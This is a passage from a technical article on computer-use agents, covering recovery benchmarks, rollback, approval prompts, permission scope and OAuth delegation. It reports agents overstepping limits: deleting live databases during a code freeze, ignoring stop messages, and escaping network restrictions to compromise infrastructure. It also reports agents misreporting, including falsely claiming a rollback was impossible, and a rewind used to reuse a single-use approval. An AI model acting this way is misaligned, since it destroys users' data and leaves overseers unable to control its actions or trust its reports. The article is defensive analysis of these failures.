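and the task can continue only if some other permitted device $d'$ has a non-empty set $\mathcal{R}_{d'}(g)$. The agent can't observe these sets directly. It has to infer them from error messages and failed attempts.

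OctoNest uses two control loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a device agent receives a subtask such as "add the fare to the spreadsheet on the laptop". At each step, it gives an instruction to the executor for one modality, reports that the subtask is done, or escalates. The executor reports whether the instruction worked and returns any output and failure details. The device agent uses this report to rephrase the instruction or switch modality. It escalates when it finds no workable route or reaches its limit on attempts.

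An orchestrator runs the outer loop and keeps an ordered plan, the results of finished subtasks and the feedback from failed ones. When a device agent succeeds, the orchestrator passes the result to the subtasks that need it. When an agent escalates a subtask, the orchestrator revises the rest of the plan and may move the subtask to another device if the user's instructions allow it. For example, if an employee asked for the row to go in the spreadsheet on her work laptop, the orchestrator should not move that subtask to her home computer.

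An agent can duplicate an action when it switches from a command to the graphical interface. If the command adds a row to a spreadsheet and then times out, and the agent adds the row again through the interface, the spreadsheet will contain the row twice. The agent needs to read the spreadsheet before it switches.

### CAPEBench

Yao and colleagues also built a benchmark, CAPEBench, to test this kind of recovery. Its 158 instances, derived from 23 original tasks, run on two Linux computers and two Android devices. The testers block nothing in some instances and block a modality, a device or both in the rest, always leaving a way to finish the task.

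The main measure is the perfect pass, which requires the agent to complete every step of a reference solution, with the intended meaning and on a permitted device. Strict success depends only on the final state. The strongest competitor was UFO3, Microsoft's orchestrator, which Yao and colleagues had extended to use all three modalities. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages.

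| Condition | Instances | OctoNest | Extended UFO3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 23 | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| Modality blocked | 42 | 54.8% | 38.1% |
| Device blocked | 36 | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Both blocked | 57 | 31.6% | 10.5% |
| All instances | 158 | 41.1% | 22.8% |

OctoNest's overall advantage was 18.35 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.33 to 28.75). The interval accounts for there being only 23 original tasks, but not for the same researchers having built both OctoNest and CAPEBench. The benchmark tests the same two kinds of switching that they designed OctoNest to perform. It also includes no failures that the agent cannot work around, where it should stop and clean up instead.

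Both systems failed many tasks when nothing was blocked, so obstacles explain only part of their failures. A blocked modality didn't lower either system's score, although the mix of tasks differs between the groups. A blocked device seems to hurt performance more.

Experiments on 82 of the instances are stronger evidence for the design than the comparison with UFO3, because they change one part of OctoNest at a time. The complete system had a perfect-pass rate of 43.9%. The rate fell to 14.6% when the device agent couldn't revise its first choice of modality and instruction, and to 22.0% when the orchestrator couldn't change its plan.

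In another version, the orchestrator learned only that a subtask had failed, not why, and the rate was 30.5%. The orchestrator moved about half of the failed subtasks to another device and retried the rest on the original one, which suggests it couldn't tell the two kinds of failure apart.

### What rollback can restore

When no other route works, the agent has to undo its earlier steps. Rewinding the conversation is the easiest form of rollback, but it restores the least. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing earlier turns from the model's prompt doesn't reverse a change to a file or a request that has already been sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between rolling back the agent's own records, a half-finished workflow, and outside effects such as payments. It found that rollback was the rarest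 capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, saves snapshots of files and running programs on the agent's own machine, recording only what has changed since the last snapshot. For remote services, it sits between the agent and the service and records a compensating action for each supported change. For example, before the agent alters a row in a remote database, Planarian stores the original values. A rollback restores the local snapshot and then runs the compensating actions, so that local files and the remote database agree again.

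Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion time in system and database administration tasks, so keeping restore points takes little extra time. But a compensating action can help only if it exists and works. An agent can write old values back to a database, but most mail services have no operation that removes a message from a stranger's inbox.

After a rollback, the agent's history may describe changes that no longer exist. Planarian adds a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping information from the failed run. Both approaches fit Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that agents recovered better with a truthful note about a mistake than with a history that hid it.

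Restoring an agent's memory can also let it reuse single-use permissions. In a second experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a user obtained a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, rewound the agent to the moment before the deletion, and had it delete a different customer's data with the same approval. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the service checked only that it was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

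Staging avoids some of these problems by holding changes back until someone reviews them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a file system that stores an agent's changes separately from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and return to an earlier version. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them.

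The same approach works for some outside actions. An agent can save an email as a draft or put a payment in a queue. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which holding such actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. But an agent can't stage a step if it needs the step's real effect to continue. For example, the verification code for the taxi claim arrives only after the website receives a real request.

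None of these systems can take back a message someone has read or a password someone has copied. The recipient or the bank may return a payment, but the agent can't make them do it.

### Three accidental deletions

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community. No attacker was involved. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. It had already been changing code during a declared freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of the app shared one database.

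Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that covered database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. So the deletion was reversible, and the agent's false statement nearly made it permanent. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

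Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had a similar experience with the open-source agent OpenClaw in February 2026. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue says she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens an agent's history to fit the model's limits. The instruction to wait was lost in the process.

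The agent began deleting emails, and Yue sent messages from her phone at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini where it was running. It deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Some may have been recoverable, because a comment in one of the agent's commands mentioned moving everything older than February 15 to the trash, where many mail services keep messages for a while.

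In both cases the safeguard was only an instruction to the model. Replit's agent could still write to the database during the freeze, and OpenClaw could still delete mail after it lost the instruction. Zhong and colleagues found both problems in their analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The model ignored an instruction in 38 reports, and an instruction dropped out of its history in 28. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that is no longer in its history. Yue's experience also suggests that a stop button should end the agent's process directly instead of adding another message to the conversation.

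The third deletion shows that an action may be reversible by one route and permanent by another. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 made a single request that deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The hosting company, Railway, allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but its programming interface deleted the data immediately, according to Abdelwahab's post for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

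Railway recovered the data, and on May 1 Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the programming interface would be reversible for 48 hours, as those through the dashboard already were. Until then, an agent that switched from the dashboard to the programming interface after a failed click would have lost the chance to undo a deletion. Systems that switch modality, as OctoNest does, need to account for such differences.

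These cases also show why a user shouldn't rely on the agent's account of the damage. Zhong and colleagues could establish how the agent reacted in some of the reports they studied. In 68% of those, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. About 40% of the incidents with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover. People are more likely to report serious losses than minor ones, so this share is probably lower among all such accidents.

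### Which actions need confirmation

When an action cannot be undone, the main remaining safeguard is to ask the user first. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving a snapshot before destructive local actions and requiring human approval for irreversible external ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds impact as a second criterion. Its system blocks some dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

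*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) uses a similar division to test phone agents. Each of its 30 exploratory safety tasks is labelled safe to complete, confirm first, or never automatic. The test checks whether the agent acted before it received confirmation and whether it changed anything after refusing. A warning in the final message earns no credit if the agent has already taken the action, such as sending an email.

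In the taxi claim, the agent could read the receipt and add the spreadsheet row without asking, because the employee can easily correct the row. It should ask before submitting the claim. Changing the bank account that receives her reimbursements could reasonably be classed as "never automatic".

A rough calculation shows where to draw the line. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is wrong, $L$ the loss that nobody can reverse, $h$ the share of wrong actions that the user would stop, and $c$ the cost of the user's attention. Asking is worthwhile if

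$$p\,h\,L > c.$$

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, the user stops 45% of wrong actions ($h = 0.45$), and each decision takes 16 seconds of time worth $30 an hour. Asking the user to confirm is then worthwhile if a wrong action would cause an irreversible loss of more than about $30. The calculation leaves out correct actions that users reject by mistake. It also treats $h$ as fixed, although $h$ probably falls as the number of prompts rises.

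### Approval fatigue

Users who face too many prompts start to approve them without reading, or turn them off. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for coding agents, since frequent prompts remove the benefit of delegation and having none exposes the user to harm. Michael and Roesner examined permission systems in 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports their finding that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and accepting an automated review that they can't inspect.

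Developers can reduce approval prompts by limiting which actions need them. Anthropic reported that letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Zhong and colleagues' file system replaces many small approvals with a review of the combined changes. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate of 99%.

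Another option is to have the user approve a whole plan at the start. This works for the general course of a task but not for details that the agent discovers later. When the employee approves "submit a claim for the taxi fare", the agent hasn't yet read the fare.

### Prompts that leave out effects elsewhere

A permission prompt can also fail because it shows only the next action. Suppose the employee tells the agent to send the finance department only the taxi receipt. While preparing the attachment, the agent copies her travel costs for the whole month into the same file. It then asks for permission to attach "receipt.pdf" and submit the claim. The file name and recipient both look right, and she can't see the problem without knowing what happened in the spreadsheet several steps earlier.

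Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how people respond to such requests. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated restrictions. The fullest prompt stated the combined effect of the pending action and the steps before it, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data. It contained the same facts as the complete log but showed how they were connected.

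| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the next action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's restrictions and complete log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted reduction relative to the complete log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The better prompts also took about twice as long as the short description and led people to reject slightly more legitimate requests.

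All four designs would probably perform worse in real use than these approval rates suggest. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one bad request in several hundred is likely to pay less attention, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Even in the experiment, people using the most detailed prompt approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, that prompt did no better than the log, with seven approvals out of 30 for each.

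Products often give users little information when asking them to approve an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in commercial coding agents show a raw command on one line, and that some other products ask only whether to allow the action.

A useful approval prompt for the taxi claim would show the receipt beside the amount on the form, list the attachment's contents and name the recipient. The software should take these details directly from the applications, because a summary written by the agent would repeat its misreading of $43 as $48. It should apply the approval only to that exact claim and ask for approval again if the amount or attachment changes before submission.

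## What an agent's permissions let it reach

Permission scope is the set of data and actions that a grant of access covers. It is often much wider than the task requires. An employee who connects her mailbox so that an agent can look up the rules for taxi fares may also let it read every message and send new ones.

What she meant, what she granted and what the agent can technically reach are three different things:

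| Scope | In the mailbox example |
|---|---|
| Meant: what the user wants the agent to do | Read the finance department's latest email about claims |
| Granted: what the permission covers | Read and send all mail |
| Reachable: what the agent can get at by any route | All mail, plus accounts on other websites that reset passwords by email |

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. In October 2026, the Associated Press reported that Meta's agent Muse had given a user's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the user's knowledge. Meta linked the disclosure to permissions the user had granted when he connected his Marketplace profile, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Warns AI Agents Could Exceed Permissions and Trigger Hard-to-Reverse Actions* (2026). If Meta is right, checking the agent's actions against its permissions would have found no violation.

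The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program should have only the access its job requires. If $N$ is the access a task needs and $R$ is everything the agent can reach, the excess is

$$R \setminus N,$$

and least privilege means making it as small as possible. The comparison has to use $R$ and not the wording of the grant, because an agent can use any access it can reach.

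Most agents have ambient authority, meaning they can use all their permissions during any task, whether or not the task needs them. For example, an agent connected to a mailbox can send mail while it is cropping a photo. By contrast, when a user picks a file in the open-file dialog of a Mac app that runs in Apple's sandbox, the app gets access to that file but not to the rest of the folder.

Ambient authority is riskier in an agent than in most other software. A window-management tool may have permission to control every app on a computer, but its code only moves windows. An agent with the same permission decides what to do as it goes along, and anything it reads can affect those decisions.

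### How one grant opens other applications

A few common grants account for most of the excess:

| Grant | What it allows directly | What else it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access on a Mac | Use of protected files across the disk | Stored mail, messages and browsing history |
| Accessibility | Reading other apps' windows, clicking and typing in them | Whatever those apps can access |
| Screen recording | Capturing the screen | Notifications and codes from any app that displays them |
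| A shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Any command the user's account may run | Other programs, network services and new programs the agent writes |
| A logged-in browser | Loading pages and submitting forms | Every site where the user is signed in |

The indirect access follows a chain. Draw an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if control of $x$ gives access to $y$, and let $G$ be the set of things the user granted. The agent's reach is then

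$$R = \{\, y : \text{a path of arrows leads from some } x \in G \text{ to } y \,\},$$

where $G$ itself counts as reachable. For example, accessibility gives control of the mail program, the mail program displays a password-reset link, and the link opens a travel-booking account. The employee granted only the first of these.

Accessibility permissions are broad because a screen reader for blind users has to read text and press buttons in any app they open. An agent with the same permission can use the mail program to display an email. The mail program is allowed to open its own data, so a rule that stops the agent from reading mail files directly doesn't keep it from reading the email on screen.

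An agent started from a terminal can inherit permissions granted for earlier work. macOS generally attributes a command to the terminal program that launched it. If the employee once gave her terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script, an agent she later starts in that terminal can also have that access, and she may not see a new prompt.

The chain can also cross devices. Many people have their phone's text messages copied to their computer. An agent with Full Disk Access on the laptop can then read the verification code for the taxi claim, even though it has no permissions on the phone.

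Some barriers remain. A bank may ask for the password again before a transfer, a physical security key requires someone to touch it, and an app can encrypt its stored files. But these measures protect only the services that use them, and the user has to know which ones do.

### The access a taxi claim needs

The expense claim needs little access in each place, and the usual grants provide far more:

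| Place | What the task needs | Usual grant | What the grant also exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | One receipt photo, one verification code | Photos and text messages | Private photos, codes for other accounts, sending texts |
| Laptop | One spreadsheet | A shell or Full Disk Access | Other documents, and often stored mail and messages |
| Company website | One claim form | A logged-in browser | Her payroll page, her bank and any other open account |
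| Email | The finance department's rules | The whole mailbox | All correspondence, and sending in her name |

Each grant looks reasonable separately, but an agent that holds several can move data between them. Suppose grant $i$ lets a program read $r_i$ kinds of data and write to $w_i$ kinds of destination. Separate programs, each with one grant, could move data along $\sum_i r_i w_i$ routes. One agent with all the grants has

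$$\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

routes. In the taxi claim, the agent can read photos, text messages, files, web accounts and mail. It can write to text messages, files, web forms and outgoing mail. That makes 20 routes, compared with five for four separate programs (two on the phone and one in each other place).

The task needs four of the 20: from photos to files for the fare, and from photos, text messages and mail to a web form for the receipt, the verification code and the cost code. All four cross an application boundary, so an employer can't solve the problem by banning transfers between applications. The other 11 routes that cross a boundary are unnecessary:

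| The agent can read | And write to | So it could |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | Outgoing mail | Send a picture of her passport to the wrong person |
| Files | Web forms | Attach a salary spreadsheet to the claim |
| Mail | Text messages | Forward a confidential message to a contact |
| Web accounts | Files | Save a bank statement in a folder she shares with colleagues |

A permission that an agent needs for its task is still too broad if it covers a whole category, such as all text messages or all websites. An agent that has to copy one code from a text message to a claims website could use the same two permissions to copy another code to the user's bank website and complete a login.

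Removing unused write access is an easy improvement. The claim doesn't require sending email or text messages, and removing those two permissions cuts the number of routes for sending data out from 20 to 10. The agent could still read more data than it needs and enter it in the wrong web form.

### Gemini's control of the Mac

On November 19, 2026, Google gave the Gemini app for Mac the ability to operate other programs. *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini's Mac app* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the feature is for paying subscribers in the United States. A user types "@Computer use" in a request, and Gemini finds the right program, makes a plan and carries it out in a background window. It can move data between web pages and local programs, and from one online service to another. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents the feature as a way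 to automate repetitive tasks.

Google lets users choose which apps Gemini may use, watch and pause its work, and approve "key actions" in advance. The choice of apps limits what Gemini can reach, and Google's definition of a key action determines which actions need approval.

Google warns that Gemini can read multi-factor authentication codes that appear in desktop or messaging apps, and that malicious text in one app could trigger an action in another, according to *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026). Google considers code editors and developer tools riskier because the agent might run shell commands or change files by mistake. If a user chooses "Always allow" for an app, the permission also covers later tasks.

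As the warning about code editors shows, any list of permitted apps can let an agent reach more than the apps it names. Many editors include a terminal, so an agent restricted to the editor may still be able to run shell commands. Similarly, permission to use a browser can give the agent access to every website where the user is signed in. For the taxi claim, permission to use the spreadsheet program and the browser also lets the agent reach her bank.

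### Apple's changes to macOS

Apple announced on October 2 that it would tighten Full Disk Access so that users could grant it only through "very explicit user action" (Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). The company had already warned that some developers' use of the permission put private data at risk, that users might not realise this, and that more autonomous agents would increase the danger (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

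The new Full Disk Access controls appeared on November 16 in a test version, macOS 27.3 beta 2. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, by the Mac developer Tsai (2026), describes the steps. When a user adds an app, the default button now offers a choice of folders. To give the app access to everything, the user has to bypass the system's protections, click a separate red button for each type of data, turn on access and enter a password.

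Apple split a second broad permission. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" let an app do things such as send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a report describing the two settings that replace it. Accessibility is for assistive technology. System & App Protection Override is for programs that automate other apps, and the user can limit which apps a program controls, for example by allowing Mail but not Messages.

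An app can still get the unrestricted version of the override, but the user must first confirm a list of what it allows, including "Browse As You on Websites" and "Monitor Everything You Do", according to Apple's support page as quoted in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026). Tsai found that the override didn't seem to include Full Disk Access, although an app could get some of the same data indirectly by controlling other apps. Separating the two permissions therefore makes the user's choice clearer but doesn't fully separate what an app can reach.

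The beta also lets users make an app ask every time it needs access, and it shows an indicator in the menu bar when one app controls another through the override. But Pogorelec notes that permissions users granted before the update stay in force, so an agent that already had broad access keeps it.

For the taxi claim, it would help to let the user limit the agent's disk access to the folder with the expense spreadsheet. Per-app limits help less with email, because access to Mail includes every message and the ability to send, while the agent only needs to read one message.

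Tsai also points out that apps can't tell the system which folders they need or find out which ones the user has allowed, so each developer has to explain the settings to users. Apple offers no read-only option either, though Tsai would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that couldn't damage it. Read-only access would protect the employee's spreadsheet from a bad edit, but it wouldn't stop an agent from copying the contents elsewhere. Tsai blocks most apps' network access for that reason, but an agent that runs on an online model needs that access.

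The writer John Gruber thinks the changes give users more control. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended, and Apple had added frightening new ones. He also said that he couldn't run an agent unattended even on a system with no data to protect. This is a fair criticism of the design, because a strict dialog adds work and protects almost nothing when the agent is on an empty machine with no connected accounts and can reach little, whatever its permissions.

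In its annual report (Form 10-K) on November 3, Apple warned investors that agents from Apple or other developers could act without a user's direction, exceed the access they had received, resist instructions or get around security measures, according to EconoTimes. They might change code, send messages or complete transactions that are hard to undo. Apple added that it may have limited ability to supervise other companies' agents. The report describes possible failures, not an incident with an Apple agent, and public companies have legal reasons to list risks broadly. It shows that Apple considers the danger material to its business, but not how often such failures occur.

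### Separate accounts on Windows and declared functions on Android

Microsoft began testing a different approach in Windows 11 in late 2025. In the preview, an agent works in its own desktop session and has its own Windows account. The user can give that account access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads.

Giving an agent a separate account reduces its ambient authority, because it doesn't start with access to everything the user has. Its commands run with the agent account's rights, so they normally can't open the user's private application data. The agent also doesn't share the user's usual browser session, and she could sign it in only to the claims website. Its access still grows with every folder and login she adds, and a Documents folder often holds tax returns as well as records of travel costs.

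Android keeps each app's private files from other apps, but an agent that can read and operate the screen gets around that separation. Google's screen automation permission gives Gemini this ability. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini works in a virtual phone environment on the device, where the user can watch, take control or stop the task. The settings include "Always allow" and "Ask".

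Android also has a narrower method, AppFunctions, in which an app's developer declares the operations that an authorised assistant can call. An expenses app could declare a function that creates a draft claim from an amount, a date and a photo. An assistant with access only to that function could not open the app's payment settings, whereas one operating the app through the screen could. The developer's code can also check each argument before creating the claim.

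Declared functions work only where developers provide them, and a function can be too broad. One called "run report" might return every employee's claims. An agent that uses the screen when no suitable function exists still needs the wider permission, so declaring functions reduces what it can reach only if the user or the system can block its use of the screen.

### Exceeding the intended scope without an attacker

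Agents sometimes use access that their users never had in mind because it helps complete the task. The programmer Simon Willison gives an example from June 2026 in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*. He had found an unwanted scrollbar in a web application he was developing. He gave a screenshot to Claude Fable 5, which was running in his terminal, asked it to look for the cause in the program's dependencies, and then walked away.

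When he came back, the agent had opened his regular Firefox browser and was showing the dialog with the scrollbar. He hadn't asked it to use a browser and hadn't thought it could operate one. It did the work in several steps:

1. It wrote small test pages to reproduce the fault and opened them in Safari.
2. It ran a Python script that listed the windows on the computer, found the right Safari window and took a screenshot of it.
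3. The dialog opened only after a click or a key press, so the agent edited the application's page templates to simulate the key.
4. To measure the text box, it started a small web server on the computer and added code to the page that sent the measurements there.

Fable then triggered a safeguard that switched the session to an Opus model, which used the same methods to find and test a fix. Nothing in Willison's account suggests any harm, and he admired the ingenuity. The agent had no browser tool, but shell access let it do all of this by running commands that opened browsers, captured windows and changed the application's code.

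The example also shows why a list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to what it can reach. Willison knew the machine well and still underestimated what the agent could do with a shell. One of the screenshots showed that he had many browser tabs open, and a screenshot like that can include the titles of unrelated tabs. An employee who lets an agent "run commands to update the spreadsheet" has even less reason to expect it to take screenshots of her browser.

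Whether Willison's agent exceeded its scope depends on how scope is defined. The agent stayed within what the shell let it reach, and probably within what he would have allowed if asked, but it went well beyond what he had mentioned. OpenAI has tested for a clearer violation, in which a model attacks a target it isn't authorised to attack.

OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built the test after its models got around restrictions on internet access during an earlier cybersecurity test. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

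The 48% violation rate comes from unusual conditions and shouldn't be expected in everyday tasks such as filing an expense claim. Sol ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the results table links the test to ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Such a task requires the model to break into something, so a model that can't succeed by permitted means has a strong incentive to try another target.

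Astra's zero violations are an impressive improvement on the same kind of task, but they don't prove that its true rate is zero. If a model violates its limits with probability $q$ in each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of seeing no violations is $(1-q)^n$. In 100 runs, a model with a true rate of 3% would still have no violations about 5% of the time. OpenAI didn't give the number of runs in its announcement.

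OpenAI also reports results on computer-use tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Lower scores are better. Astra scored 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. All the models used the same simple control software, without the confirmations and automatic review that OpenAI's customers normally have. These results are more relevant to office work than those of the hacking test, but OpenAI designed the comparison, and products may add different protections.

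Newer models may therefore respect limits much better than those from early 2026. Better behaviour makes an agent less likely to misuse its access, but narrow permissions still limit the harm if it does. They also help when an agent tries to stay within its task but misunderstands it and, for example, opens the wrong employee's folder.

### Permissions for a single task

A task-specific permission system gives an agent access for one job and withdraws it afterwards. Each permission names a resource and an operation, with conditions if necessary. For the taxi claim, the rules could be:

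| Resource | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Photos | Read the one photo the employee selects |
| Text messages | Read the next message from the claims website, within ten minutes |
| Expense spreadsheet | Read it and add one row |
| Mailbox | Read messages from the finance department's address |
| Claims website | Submit one claim of up to $100 |

Software outside the model has to enforce these rules, since an instruction can drop out of the model's history, as Summer Yue's did. But no single program has the information to enforce them all. The operating system can distinguish a spreadsheet from a photo but usually not one sender's email from another's. The mail service can identify the sender, and only the claims website has a reliable record of how many claims the agent has submitted. A connector that exposes narrow functions could enforce its own row of the table, but a general permission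 to control the screen would let the agent bypass it.

Such rules are worth having however capable the agent is. The employee already knows that a taxi claim shouldn't involve her private photos or outgoing mail, so she loses nothing by blocking both. The rules also protect her against errors that neither she nor the developer has thought of, provided those errors require access not listed in the table.

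The main objection is that nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will need. The email with the rules may refer to a list of cost codes on a shared drive, or the taxi company may have sent the receipt to her personal mailbox. Suppose a task needs five permissions and the initial rules include each one with an independent probability of 95%. The agent will then have to stop at least once in

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

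of tasks. It must ask for more access, find another route or give up. Finding another route may be undesirable if the missing permission was a deliberate limit.

Asking each time leads to approval fatigue. "Always allow" removes the repeated prompts, but the agent's standing access then grows from task to task. If there are $m$ apps, each task uses $k$ of them chosen at random, and the user always allows those the agent requests, the expected number of permitted apps after $n$ tasks is

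$$m\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)^n\right].$$

If each task uses three of 12 apps, picked at random, and the agent keeps every permission it gets, it would have access to about 11 apps after ten tasks, although it never needs more than three at once. Real users return to the same few apps, so the number would usually grow more slowly. Permissions that expire at the end of each task would prevent the growth, but the agent would have to ask for them again next time.

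Developers can reduce the number of approval prompts without returning to broad grants. The employee's own choices can serve as permission, as when she selects the receipt photo. A language model could draft the rules from her request before the agent reads any email or web page, and she could approve them all at once. The rules could also be looser for reading than for writing, since opening the wrong policy document does less damage than making a wrong payment. Looser reading rules are safer when the agent has few ways to send data out.

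An automatic reviewer can handle some of the remaining requests. OpenAI tested one called Auto-review, which can refuse an agent's proposed actions. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the computer-use safety test by about four fifths, from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's by a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%. In a separate evaluation, Astra never tried to get around a refusal, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible.

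These figures measure only the benefit. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but it does not say in its announcement how often Auto-review does this. A full test of the trade-off would run the same agent on the same ordinary tasks under each of three settings: broad permissions, app-level limits and task-specific rules. It would record completed tasks, unnecessary access and how often the agent had to ask the user.

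## Delegated authority and the identity of the agent

When the company website receives a taxi claim, it has to identify whose request it is. How much it can determine depends on how the agent connects.

| How the agent connects | What the website can tell | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the employee's open browser | The request belongs to her valid session | End the session, which logs her out too |
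| Logs in with her password | She seems to have logged in from another browser | End that session and change the password |
| Presents a grant of its own | This agent is acting for her, within certain limits | Withdraw the grant |

An agent that uses an employee's session or password is impersonating her, even if she asked it to. The website can't distinguish the agent from her, so it gives the agent all her rights. Under delegation, the agent identifies itself and presents proof that she has granted it limited permissions.

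When an agent impersonates an employee, the log records only the employee's name. If the finance department later finds a $48 claim for a $43 fare, the employee can't prove that an agent typed the number, and a dishonest employee could blame an agent she never used. Delegation wouldn't prevent the mistake, but the log would show which agent made it. The website could also set separate rules for agents, such as letting them submit claims but not change the bank account for reimbursements.

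### How OAuth limits a grant

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to an online account without giving it their password. In MCP's version, the agent's host application contains a client that wants to use the claims service. An authorization server logs the employee in and issues access tokens, which are strings of characters that the claims service accepts as proof of permission. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), connecting the agent would go roughly like this:

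1. The client sends the claims service a request without a token. The service refuses it and replies with the scope it requires, such as "claims:submit", and directions for finding the authorization server. A scope is a named permission.
2. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, naming the service and the scopes it wants.
3. She logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a temporary code back to the client through her browser.
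4. The client checks which server the reply came from, if the reply names one. It then trades the code for an access token, using a secret it created earlier, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The claims service checks that the token is valid, covers the operation and names this service as its audience.

Audience restriction limits a token to one service. If the claims service tried to use the employee's token at her mailbox, the mailbox would have to reject it.

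Expiry limits the damage from theft. A thief who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average. But the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again. This lets an agent continue a long task while she is away, but it also means the agent may keep its access long after the first access token expires.

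If the agent needs another permission partway through, the client should request the new scopes together with all those it requested before. With $S_k$ as the scopes after $k$ such requests and $C_{k+1}$ as those the service asks for next,

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \cup C_{k+1}.$$

Under this rule, an agent that once needed permission to delete a draft would still request that permission when it only has to read a claim. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents the rule as a clarification that helps long-running tasks. The rule does prevent interruptions, but permissions accumulate unless the client starts again with a smaller set.

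An OAuth scope such as "claims:submit" can't express "one claim of up to $100". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry such details, but the service has to define and enforce them.

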